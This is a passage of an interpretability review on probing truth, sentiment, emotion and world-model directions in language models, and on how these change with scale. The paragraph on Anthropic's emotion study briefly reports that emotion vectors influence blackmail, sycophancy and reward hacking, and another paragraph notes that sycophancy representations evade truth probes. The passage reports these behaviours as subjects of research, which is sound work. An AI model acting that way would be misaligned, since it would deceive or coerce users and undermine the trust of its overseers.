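The difference-in-means direction from the cities statements already has nearly its full effect on the model's answers at 13B, and that effect barely changes at 70B. The logistic regression direction from the same statements has about twice as much effect at 70B as at 13B. This increase is not good evidence that truth becomes more causal with size, because the 13B model already has a direction with strong influence, which logistic regression finds less well. Logistic regression tilts away from overlapping features, so its improvement could mean that those features overlap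 less at 70B.

For number statements, both methods have a larger effect at 70B, probably because of the geometry. When the two sets are the same size, the combined difference in means is the average of their separate directions. These directions are nearly opposite at 13B, so they mostly cancel and produce only a small shift.

The last row of the table shows a limit of the whole test. Marks and Tegmark derived that direction from text that has no truth value and ends in either a likely or an unlikely token, yet it still moved the verdict from false to true by about 0.7 at both sizes. Truth and text probability correlate at 0.95 among the Spanish translations, so a direction for plausible text can produce much of the same effect as a truth direction. The interventions cover only these statements and only the two larger models.

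### Negated statements

Negation is a harder test because it reverses a statement's truth while leaving its topic unchanged. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt an earlier kind of probe, a small neural network, on LLaMA 30B, training it on all topics but one and testing it on the one left out. At the last layer, the probe classified 82.6% of scientific facts correctly but only 40.8% of their negations. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 52.6%.

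They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to minimise

[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second requires one of them to be close to 0. A probe can satisfy both by detecting the word "not", and the last-layer probe did this. Its average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%.

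Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that such probes were probably not finding truth at all. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer a less pessimistic explanation. In their account, truth occupies two dimensions. A general direction t_G separates true from false in every statement, while a polarity-sensitive direction t_P reverses when the statement contains a negation. With suitable scaling, the directions from false to true are

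affirmative statements: t_G + t_P

negated statements: t_G − t_P

The algebra is the same as for the number statements. If t_P is longer than t_G, a probe trained on affirmative statements gives reversed answers on negated ones even though the model represents truth. Training the probe on both kinds cancels t_P and recovers t_G.

Vicidomini's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B fit this account closely. A direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on negated statements. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415. If these two directions are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

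Marks and Tegmark suggest that a feature like t_P might represent how closely the things named in a statement are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China." Such a feature would therefore correlate with truth positively in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones. On this reading, the failure on negation occurs because the model represents association more strongly than truth.

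*Truth is Universal* reports the two-dimensional pattern in four models, which are versions of Gemma 7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B. A classifier based on this pattern separated simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. The models are too similar in size to show a trend with scale. In a discussion of the paper, its author accepted that t_G might be a combination of other features.

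The relation between affirmative and negated statements also changes from layer to layer. Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities is opposite to the direction for the negated statements. The two directions are at right angles a little later and eventually align. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar sequence. Probes for simple facts were almost perfect from layer 4, but their AUROC on negated facts was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered only in the middle layers. A large model probed at too early a layer can therefore look like a small one. Levinstein and Herrmann probed only layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, so their results may not describe its middle layers.

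### How a truth direction could arise in training

A model trained to predict text gets no direct reward for separating true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the distinction still helps it predict text, because true statements tend to occur near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. In a collection of news articles labelled for factuality, two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore better predict the next statement.

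The team tested this idea with artificial sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. An example is "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". In a share ρ of the sequences, both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. With many possible attributes, knowing which kind of sequence it is processing saves the model

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second attribute. The saving is 1 bit if half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

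In a simplified one-layer transformer, Ravfogel and colleagues could trace how the truth signal forms. Attention adds up contributions from the subject and the attribute. "France" contributes its expected attribute and subtracts itself:

(Paris) − (France)

An attribute does the reverse, so "Paris" contributes (France) − (Paris), and "Rome" contributes (Italy) − (Rome). For "France, Paris", the terms cancel. For "France, Rome", four terms remain. If each has length 1 and they are all at right angles to each other, their sum has length 2.

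Transformers normalise each activation, rescaling it to a fixed length, which turns this difference in length into a difference in direction. Suppose the activation also has a constant component of length 1 at right angles to the rest. When the whole activation is rescaled to length 1, that component stays at 1 in the true sequence but shrinks to 1/√(1 + 2²), or about 0.45, in the false one, so a linear probe can separate the two. The same rescaling makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true statement. In the trained networks, probes did no better than chance before normalisation and separated the classes after it.

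Training went through two phases. With 99% of sequences true, a one-layer network memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches and still predicted correct attributes after false statements. The truth direction appeared abruptly around 7,500 batches, and the network then became less confident after false statements. Small transformers trained on ordinary sentences from CounterFact, a collection of factual claims, went through the same two phases.

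Ravfogel and colleagues do not expect the exact mechanism to operate in full-sized models, but Llama 3 8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts. The probability it gave to a correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction generally raised that probability.

The experiments did not test whether larger models form better truth directions. A network of width 256 was enough to form one with 512 subjects, so a truth direction does not in itself require a large model. Size could still matter indirectly, because a model can only check a statement against an attribute it has memorised, and larger models memorise more facts.

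### Capability, knowledge and parameter count

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes transfer to negated statements in more models in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics, then tested the probes on the negations of those statements. The table shows the number of topics on which the probes succeeded.

| Model | Base version | Version tuned for chat or instructions |
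|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 | 6 |

They conclude that consistent truth directions appear only in capable models, and that the type of probe matters little in the stronger ones. In the two-dimensional account, this would mean that t_P becomes weaker relative to t_G. As a control, they gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights. Probes on one topic then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes do not create the structure.

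The table makes the trend look stronger than it is because Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a topic can pass with a probe barely better than guessing. Llama 3.1 8B also matches the larger Llama 2 13B, which suggests that the trend reflects training or general capability rather than parameter count. The earlier failure on LLaMA 30B, which is more than twice the size of Llama 2 13B, also shows that size is not enough, although the layers and statements differed.

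Vicidomini examined the role of knowledge directly by measuring how often each of 14 models, with roughly 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, completed CounterFact statements correctly. For each model, Vicidomini then compared the AUROC of a full linear probe with that of the single direction along which pairs of true and false statements differ most. A large gap would mean that one direction misses much of what the model represents about truth.

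| Model | Facts completed correctly | Single direction | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| Granite 1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Granite 3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |

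Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up fewer dimensions in models that know more, at least within a family. The figures support this for Llama but not for Granite, and the Qwen gap rises before it falls. Many of the differences are small compared with the sampling error of about 0.022 in each AUROC. Readability increases more consistently, with the full probe scoring higher on the larger model at every step in the table. The larger models also know more of the facts, which may explain the improvement.

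After the layer where truth is easiest to read, attention continues to support the truth direction, while the feed-forward networks tend to write in the opposite direction. Switching off the feed-forward networks in the next three layers raised the AUROC in all nine models tested, by 0.05 to 0.21. This opposition also seemed to depend on scale in the first four models Vicidomini studied, but across ten models it did not follow parameter count. Vicidomini adds that 250 pairs of statements are too few to rule a trend in or out.

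### One truth direction or several

Truth probes transfer beyond simple statements with mixed success. *How well do truth probes generalise?* describes about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, trained on 18 datasets that range from city locations to film reviews. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy available on other datasets. This measure divides a probe's accuracy by that of the best probe trained on the target dataset, so it overstates how well weak probes do on hard datasets. For example, if the best probe scores 60%, a probe that scores 50% by guessing recovers 83% of the available accuracy.

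Bao and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements and found that it transferred well enough to help filter Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with 55% of all answers. Azizian (2025) reports in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that probes that judge answers do not transfer well between tasks. Combining several probes did not solve the problem, probably because the activations for each task form a separate cluster.

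*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) could reconcile these results. It proposes that some truth directions apply to every domain, others to a few and others to just one. Training a probe on all the domains together finds a general direction, while training it on one may find a direction that works only there. Post-training, which follows the initial training on text prediction, can also change how the model represents different kinds of untruth. It moved the representation of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, away from those of other kinds, and probes for factual truth then failed to detect sycophancy.

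Differences between kinds of facts do not clearly shrink as models get larger. Vicidomini fitted a separate direction for each of 33 relations, such as a person's mother tongue or a country's continent, and compared how these directions lie relative to one another across models. All 91 pairs of models agreed to some extent, with an average correlation of 0.80 after correction for measurement noise. Average agreement with the other models was 0.80 for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 0.76 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 3B.

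### Truth, probability and common belief

A probe that appears to detect truth might detect probable text instead. Marks and Tegmark used negation to separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. Truth and probability correlate at −0.63 among negated statements about cities and at −0.89 among negated statements about Spanish translations. Probes trained on probable and improbable text did worse than chance on sets with negative correlations like these, while probes trained on true and false statements often transferred to them. The models therefore represent something about truth beyond the probability of the text.

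Common belief is much harder to rule out. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would earn a probe nearly the same score as truth, including "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". Labelled data cannot easily separate them, because researchers need statements that they can label with confidence, and people mostly agree about those. Methods based on consistency have the same problem. For any statement x and any property P, logic guarantees that

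Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be as coherent as a probe for truth. The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues does not distinguish the two either, because its "true" attribute is the most frequent one in the training data.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, partly tests whether probes capture more than the likelihood of a statement. In *How well do truth probes generalise?*, 94.6% of the probes that transferred well did. But the dataset may not be able to separate truth from what people think, according to the post, and a commenter pointed out that some of its official answers are disputed or out of date.

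The evidence that truth directions become clearer with scale comes mainly from statements about cities, translations, numbers and similar uncontroversial facts. A direction for what is widely believed would have produced the same trend if it also became clearer with scale. To tell the two apart, researchers would need statements that most people get wrong but that the model has enough evidence to get right. A large model is more likely to have that evidence than a small one.

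## Sentiment and emotion directions

Sentiment, whether a text expresses a positive or negative attitude, is easier to study than truth because people can label it without checking facts. It also directly helps a model predict text. For example, a reviewer who has just called a film dull is unlikely to recommend it. Because sentiment is so common and useful, it might form a clear direction even in small models. Larger models would then have little to improve, except by distinguishing particular emotions within positive and negative sentiment.

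### A single unit for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever found a representation of sentiment before the first transformers appeared. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), they trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network reads text in order and keeps one running state of 4,096 numbers. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the final state, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and noticed that one of the numbers tracked sentiment. A threshold on that number alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on the whole state. Fixing the number at 1 or −1 during generation produced positive or negative reviews, though some of the negative ones still contained positive sentences.

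This "sentiment neuron" is a concept direction that lies along the axis of a single neuron. The network had roughly as many parameters as there were reviews in its training data, making it about as large as the smallest GPT-2. Radford and colleagues credit sufficient capacity, data and computing time for the result, but they don't report whether smaller networks develop the same unit. Training only on opinionated text may also have made up for the network's small size.

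### Five methods and one direction

In transformers, the sentiment direction is usually spread over many coordinates. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for it using short film reviews built from a template, such as "I thought this movie was terrible, I hated it." They applied five methods to the activations at the adjectives. Difference in means and logistic regression use sentiment labels. Two other methods work without labels. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters and joins their centres, and principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction of greatest variance. The fifth method, distributed alignment search, adjusts a direction until interventions along it have the largest possible effect on the output.

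The intervention takes two texts of opposite sentiment and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along the direction d, which has length 1:

h′ = h − (h·d)d + (h_other·d)d

The table compares the directions in GPT-2 Small and shows how often the swap reversed the output's sentiment in Pythia 1.4B, at the best layer for each method. The real reviews come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of human-labeled sentences from film reviews.

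| Method | Cosine with difference in means | Reversals, template reviews | Reversals, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1.00 | 82% | 17% |
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 86% | 17% |
| PCA | 0.95 | 73% | 12% |
| K-means | 0.83 | 73% | 15% |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.87 | 100% | 54% |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0% | 1% |

The lowest cosine similarity between any two of the five methods' directions was 0.73, far above the typical value of about 0.04 for random directions at GPT-2 Small's width of 768. But similar directions can have very different effects, and distributed alignment search reversed three times as many real reviews as any other method. Tigges and colleagues warn that this method can overfit or push activations outside their normal range. Overfitting to the template cannot explain its lead on real reviews, though, because it was trained only on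 template reviews. Searching for two or three dimensions instead of one reduced the reversals on real reviews to 49% and 39%, respectively.

The sentiment direction also responds to negation, which many truth probes failed to handle. In GPT-2 Small, the word "fail" in "You never fail" starts on the negative side and moves to the positive side in later layers. Across 27 such examples, 78% to 100% of the negated words changed sides between the first and tenth layers, depending on the method.

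A single sentiment direction may still be a simplification. Suppose x is a direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative, and y is the sentiment direction. Then x + y points towards positive words and x − y towards negative ones, so a model with one two-sided sentiment direction can have exactly the same geometry as a model with separate positive and negative directions. Tigges and colleagues also suspect that the direction would split into more specific kinds of sentiment on closer study.

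### Sentiment stored at punctuation

To measure how much a model relies on the sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues removed it from Pythia 2.8B's activations at every token and layer. They used real reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the direction lowered it to 62%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

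Removing the direction only at commas caused an 18-point drop, nearly half of the total effect, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. The model evidently stores the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows and uses it later. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with an average one caused a 19-point drop, so almost everything the commas contributed to this task lay along the sentiment direction.

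A second experiment used stories such as one in which John hates parties and Mary loves them. Each story ends with an invitation to a gala and the words "John feels very", which the model should continue with "nervous" rather than "excited". Tigges and colleagues swapped in information from a story with the opposite preferences, while keeping the model's attention pattern fixed. Swapping the phrases about parties without their commas reduced the model's preference for the right word by 38%, swapping only the commas reduced it by 37%, and swapping both reduced it by 75%. Punctuation mattered more when the characters' preferences were further from the story's ending. With no text in between, swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases before them, but with 22 irrelevant tokens in between it had 1.15 times the effect. These results support Marks and Tegmark's choice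 to read truth at the full stop.

The experiments do not show whether larger models summarise more, because Tigges and colleagues changed the task along with the model size. They used GPT-2 Small for the template reviews, Pythia 1.4B for most interventions on real reviews and Pythia 2.8B for the party stories. Even GPT-2 Small gathered information about sentiment at a neutral word, the second "movie" in the template.

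The paper's one direct comparison of model sizes covers four GPT-2 models. It fits k-means to adjectives and tests it on other adjectives and on verbs. GPT-2 Small already scored 100% on both in layers 1 to 9, so the larger models could not do better. The scores are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that each test had only about a dozen words. On a harder test, which used adverbs describing how a traveller walked, layer 6 of GPT-2 Small scored 84.2% and layer 11 of GPT-2 Medium scored 94.7%. The percentages suggest that this test had 38 sentences, so the difference would be four sentences. The published scores cover only the first half of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, so they can't establish a trend across model sizes.

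### Seven emotions in two model families

A positive-negative axis cannot separate anger from sadness. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, tested finer distinctions with about 400,000 Reddit-style texts in seven classes: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. They trained a probe on the last token's activation at the final layer and tested it on held-out texts. These had equal numbers from each class, so guessing would score 14.3%. They also asked each model to name the emotion.

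| Model | Model's own answer | Probe, base version | Probe, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.0% | 69.1% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62.0% | 73.1% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 76.4% | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.7% | 75.7% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.1% | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.8% | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 76.1% | 77.2% |

Probe accuracy rises with each increase in model size in both families, but the accuracy of the models' answers rises much more. For the chat versions of Qwen3, the gap between probe and answer accuracy shrinks from 20.7 points to 1.9. The smallest model's activations contain a good deal of information about emotion that is not reflected in its answers.

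The trend in probe accuracy is hard to interpret because Qwen3-32B produced the labels and also rewrote or generated many of the texts. A larger Qwen3 model may match the labels better partly because it resembles the model that assigned them. Accuracy rises by about 7.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters for Qwen3 and 3.6 for Llama, which is consistent with this bias, although other differences between the families could also explain the gap. Prompt format affects scores about as much as model size does. Putting the same text in the chat format raised the scores of the tuned Llama models by 2.3 to 5.2 points, compared with 3.3 points for an eightfold increase in parameters.

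Zhang and Zhong used small networks with a hidden layer rather than linear probes, so their probes can detect emotions that no single direction separates. They also did not control for the models' different widths. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* found a sudden jump for emotion probes at a width of about 2,000 across different model families, but Zhang and Zhong's results show no sign of one. Accuracy rises by 3.4 points between the two smallest Qwen3 models, whose widths are 1,024 and 2,048, and by 3.6 points at the next step up in size.

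Zhang and Zhong also plot the emotions as clusters, which are broad and overlapping in Qwen3 0.6B and tight in the two 8B models. But they drew the plots from the probe's seven output probabilities, not from the activations, and a more accurate and confident probe produces tighter clusters whatever the geometry of the activations. Anger and disgust overlap almost completely in all four models plotted, so scale does not separate every pair even in plots that favour separation.

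### Emotion hierarchies

Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, tested whether larger models arrange emotions in deeper hierarchies, with optimism, for example, as a kind of joy. They gave GPT-2 (1.5B) and three Llama 3.1 models 5,000 sentences, each followed by "The emotion in this sentence is", and recorded the probabilities of 135 emotion words as the next token. If Yₙₐ is the probability of word a after sentence n, then

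C(a, b) = Σₙ Yₙₐ·Yₙᵦ

measures how often a model considers both words suitable. Dividing C(a, b) by the sum of C(a, i) over all words i gives b's share of a's total. Emotion a becomes a child of b if b's share of a's total exceeds a threshold and also exceeds a's share of b's total. With a threshold of 0.3, optimism would be a child of joy if joy made up 40% of optimism's total and optimism made up 10% of joy's.

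GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree, while the Llama 3.1 trees grew deeper from 8B to 70B to 405B. This held at several thresholds. The 70B model's tree was also deeper than the 8B model's when Okawa and colleagues reworded the prompt or used human-labelled Reddit comments. The correlation between the groups in the trees and a standard chart of human emotion categories rose from 0.38 at 8B to 0.64 at 70B, then fell to 0.51 at 405B.

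The trees describe outputs, so they are weak evidence about activations. The Qwen3 results show that a model's answers about emotion can improve far more than the information in its activations. The trees also change with the prompt. When Okawa and colleagues told the 405B model to answer as 26 different kinds of people, it produced 26 different trees, and a tree's total path length had a correlation of 0.84 with the accuracy of the answers. Since the parameters were the same each time, a tree partly measures how well the model performs the task under a given prompt.

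Okawa and colleagues also clustered the models' internal representations of the 135 emotions. They report more levels in larger models, but the groups diverged from the psychological categories, so they prefer the trees built from outputs. The internal clusters are more relevant to how activations change with size, but they are only suggestive, because hierarchical clustering arranges any set of points into a tree, even random ones, and the paper compares the trees' depth visually.

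### What emotion directions do in a frontier model

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, studies emotion directions in a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To find each emotion's direction, they averaged the activations over its stories, starting from the 50th token, and subtracted the average across all emotions, which extends the difference in means to many classes. They then removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text to reduce the influence of unrelated features.

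The resulting vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. A parent's message about a daughter's first steps activates the "happy" vector without naming the emotion. In a sentence about taking a painkiller, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous changes the activations.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors influence choices by asking the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. They calculated an Elo score for each activity from these choices, then added an emotion vector to the activations at the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change an activity's chance of being chosen over a given alternative from 50% to about 77% and 15%, respectively. Across 35 emotions,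 the effect of adding a vector correlated at 0.85 with how well its natural activation had predicted the model's preferences.

The vectors also affect behaviour that matters for safety, including blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Sofroniew and colleagues call such patterns functional emotions and say they do not imply subjective experience. The vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current part of the text, not a lasting state of the assistant or any other character.

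Zhang and Zhong, by contrast, could detect the emotion of a user's message hundreds of tokens into the reply, in Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Both findings can be right, because a reply to an angry message may stay conciliatory throughout, and a probe could be used to predict the original anger from that tone. The Anthropic study shows what emotion directions can do in one frontier model, but not whether they became clearer or more influential as models grew.

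### Whether scale adds finer distinctions

There is good evidence that small models clearly represent the sentiment of single words. In GPT-2 Small, k-means separated positive from negative adjectives in the table of starting vectors, before any layer had run. Most of the spelling signal also came from the starting vectors, and it did not grow reliably with model size. By contrast, LLaMA-2 7B, which is more than 50 times larger than GPT-2 Small, still grouped statements about numbers by their wording rather than their truth. The presence of sentiment in small models also fits the toy models of superposition, in which common features form before rare ones.

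But the comparison with truth favours sentiment, because "terrible" is negative in almost any sentence, while the truth of "Baghdad is in China" depends on combining the words and knowing the fact. Sarcasm, or a review that praises the acting and condemns the plot, would be a fairer test, but none of these studies measures how the representation of such cases changes with model size.

The evidence on finer distinctions is mixed. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect accuracy, the probe on the chat version of Qwen3 scores 67% at 0.6B and 77% at 8B, so most of what it can detect about the seven emotions is already present in the smallest model. The models' own answers rise from 43% to 75%. Scale seems to improve how well the models use emotional information more than how much of it is present in their activations, at least for these broad classes.

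Distinctions among closely related emotions might depend more on model size, but there is little data. When Llama 3.1 405B had to identify the emotion in a scenario, it chose the correct word from 135 options only 15.2% of the time, though its answer fell in the correct one of six broad groups 87.1% of the time. Some of the wrong answers must be near-synonyms of the correct word, and there are no matching figures for the smaller Llama models. A direct test would fit linear probes of equal width to one series of models, such as Pythia, using texts with human labels for both sentiment and specific emotions. If scale mainly adds finer distinctions, accuracy at telling positive from negative should level off at a small model size, while accuracy on specific emotions should keep rising.

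## Probes for space, time and board states

When a text describes something with many connected parts, such as a game board or a region with cities, researchers often say that a language model that keeps track of it has a world model. The term has broader uses, but here it means an internal encoding of the described thing's state that a probe can decode and that drives the language model's output.

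### A board inferred from lists of moves

The clearest example is Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small transformer on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A square can therefore change colour many times in a game, and the current colours determine which moves are legal.

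Othello-GPT is trained on lists of moves and never receives the board. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

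They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, so the network seemed to encode the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear encoding of the board state in Othello-GPT when they labeled discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. A linear probe for mine, yours and empty was 99.6% accurate, compared with 75.0% for black, white and empty.

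Simple algebra shows why the colours defeat a linear probe. Let m be 1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Then

colour = m·t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A disc is black when m and t are both 1 or both −1. These two cases are opposite corners of a square, and no flat boundary separates them from the other two corners. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. A low linear score can therefore mean that the researcher chose labels that do not match the model's encoding, which is a risk in any comparison of model sizes.

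Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. They adjusted the activation at the latest move until their probe decoded a different colour for one square, and repeated this at each later layer because those layers also draw on unedited information. Nanda and colleagues instead added the "mine" or "yours" direction. If the network uses the represented board, its predictions should match the legal moves on the edited board. Without an intervention, there were 2.72 wrong or missing moves per board on average. Li and colleagues' method reduced this to 0.12, and adding the linear direction reduced it to 0.10. Othello-GPT therefore has a world model in the sense used here.

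The network also seems to choose moves in other ways. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules are enough late in the game, when more of the empty squares are legal moves. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked at that stage, with 0.11 errors per board.

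These experiments demonstrate a mechanism in one network of about 25 million parameters and do not test for a trend with size. Related work suggests that the mechanism is common. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports linear board encodings and successful interventions in a model trained on chess games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports similar board features in seven models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, but these models differ in much more than size. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that Hazineh and colleagues found a linear board encoding even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and that the encoding became stronger with depth.

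### Maps and timelines in Llama-2 and Pythia

The best-known comparison of sizes is by Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They gave language models the names of places, people, artworks and events, and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. Linear regressions then predicted latitude and longitude, or a date. The score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

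where y is a true value, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. These are the scores on held-out names for Llama-2.

| Dataset | Names | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
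| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Every score rises with model size. Scores also rise across six Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. But the Llama-2 models score far higher than Pythia, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. The amount of data may matter at least as much as the number of parameters.

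Asking the model for a place's coordinates made little or no difference to the probe scores. Larger models seem to retrieve more about a place or person from the name alone. For spelling, by contrast, the part of the signal that grew with model size appeared only when the model was asked for the spelling.

*How High Is 0.6?* reports that a predictor using only the spelling of place names reaches an R² of 0.33 on New York, and the 70B model's 0.36 is within that baseline's margin of error. This weakens the evidence for Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities, which they based on the 70B model's relatively good result on New York. The trend for release dates is more robust. The probe achieved 71% to 78% of the possible improvement over the baseline in the 7B model and 85% to 88% in the 70B model.

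A probe could also score well on a model that has no map. If the model has a separate feature for each country, the probe can attach the average coordinates of France to the France feature, those of Japan to the Japan feature, and so on. The probe would then have learned the map from its training labels. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one block of names at a time when training the probe and tested it on that block. The blocks were countries, US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. For each name, the error is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Each cell below gives the error with the block included in training, then with it left out.

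| Block left out | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.071, 0.170 | 0.068, 0.156 | 0.071, 0.164 |
| US state | 0.144, 0.192 | 0.144, 0.189 | 0.121, 0.188 |
| New York borough | 0.331, 0.473 | 0.319, 0.470 | 0.262, 0.433 |
| Century of death | 0.129, 0.133 | 0.121, 0.126 | 0.115, 0.119 |
| Decade of release | 0.147, 0.158 | 0.141, 0.152 | 0.105, 0.122 |
| Year of headline | 0.258, 0.264 | 0.223, 0.235 | 0.182, 0.200 |

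For countries and states that the probes had not seen, a tenfold increase in parameters barely changed the error. The probes tended to place an unseen country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They did better on unseen periods and improved with model size, although a missing decade usually lies between two decades that the probe has seen. The evidence that larger models have better representations is therefore stronger for time than for space.

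Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons whose weights align with the probe's direction. One neuron in Llama-2 7B had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. Fixing it at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Switching off another neuron, which tracks location, mainly hurt predictions such as "Europe" at the end of a sentence about one of Europe's tallest volcanoes. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) steered the same model's behaviour with curved features for time and space. These interventions are good evidence that Llama-2 7B uses the information, but neither set includes a comparison with larger models.

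### How much word associations explain

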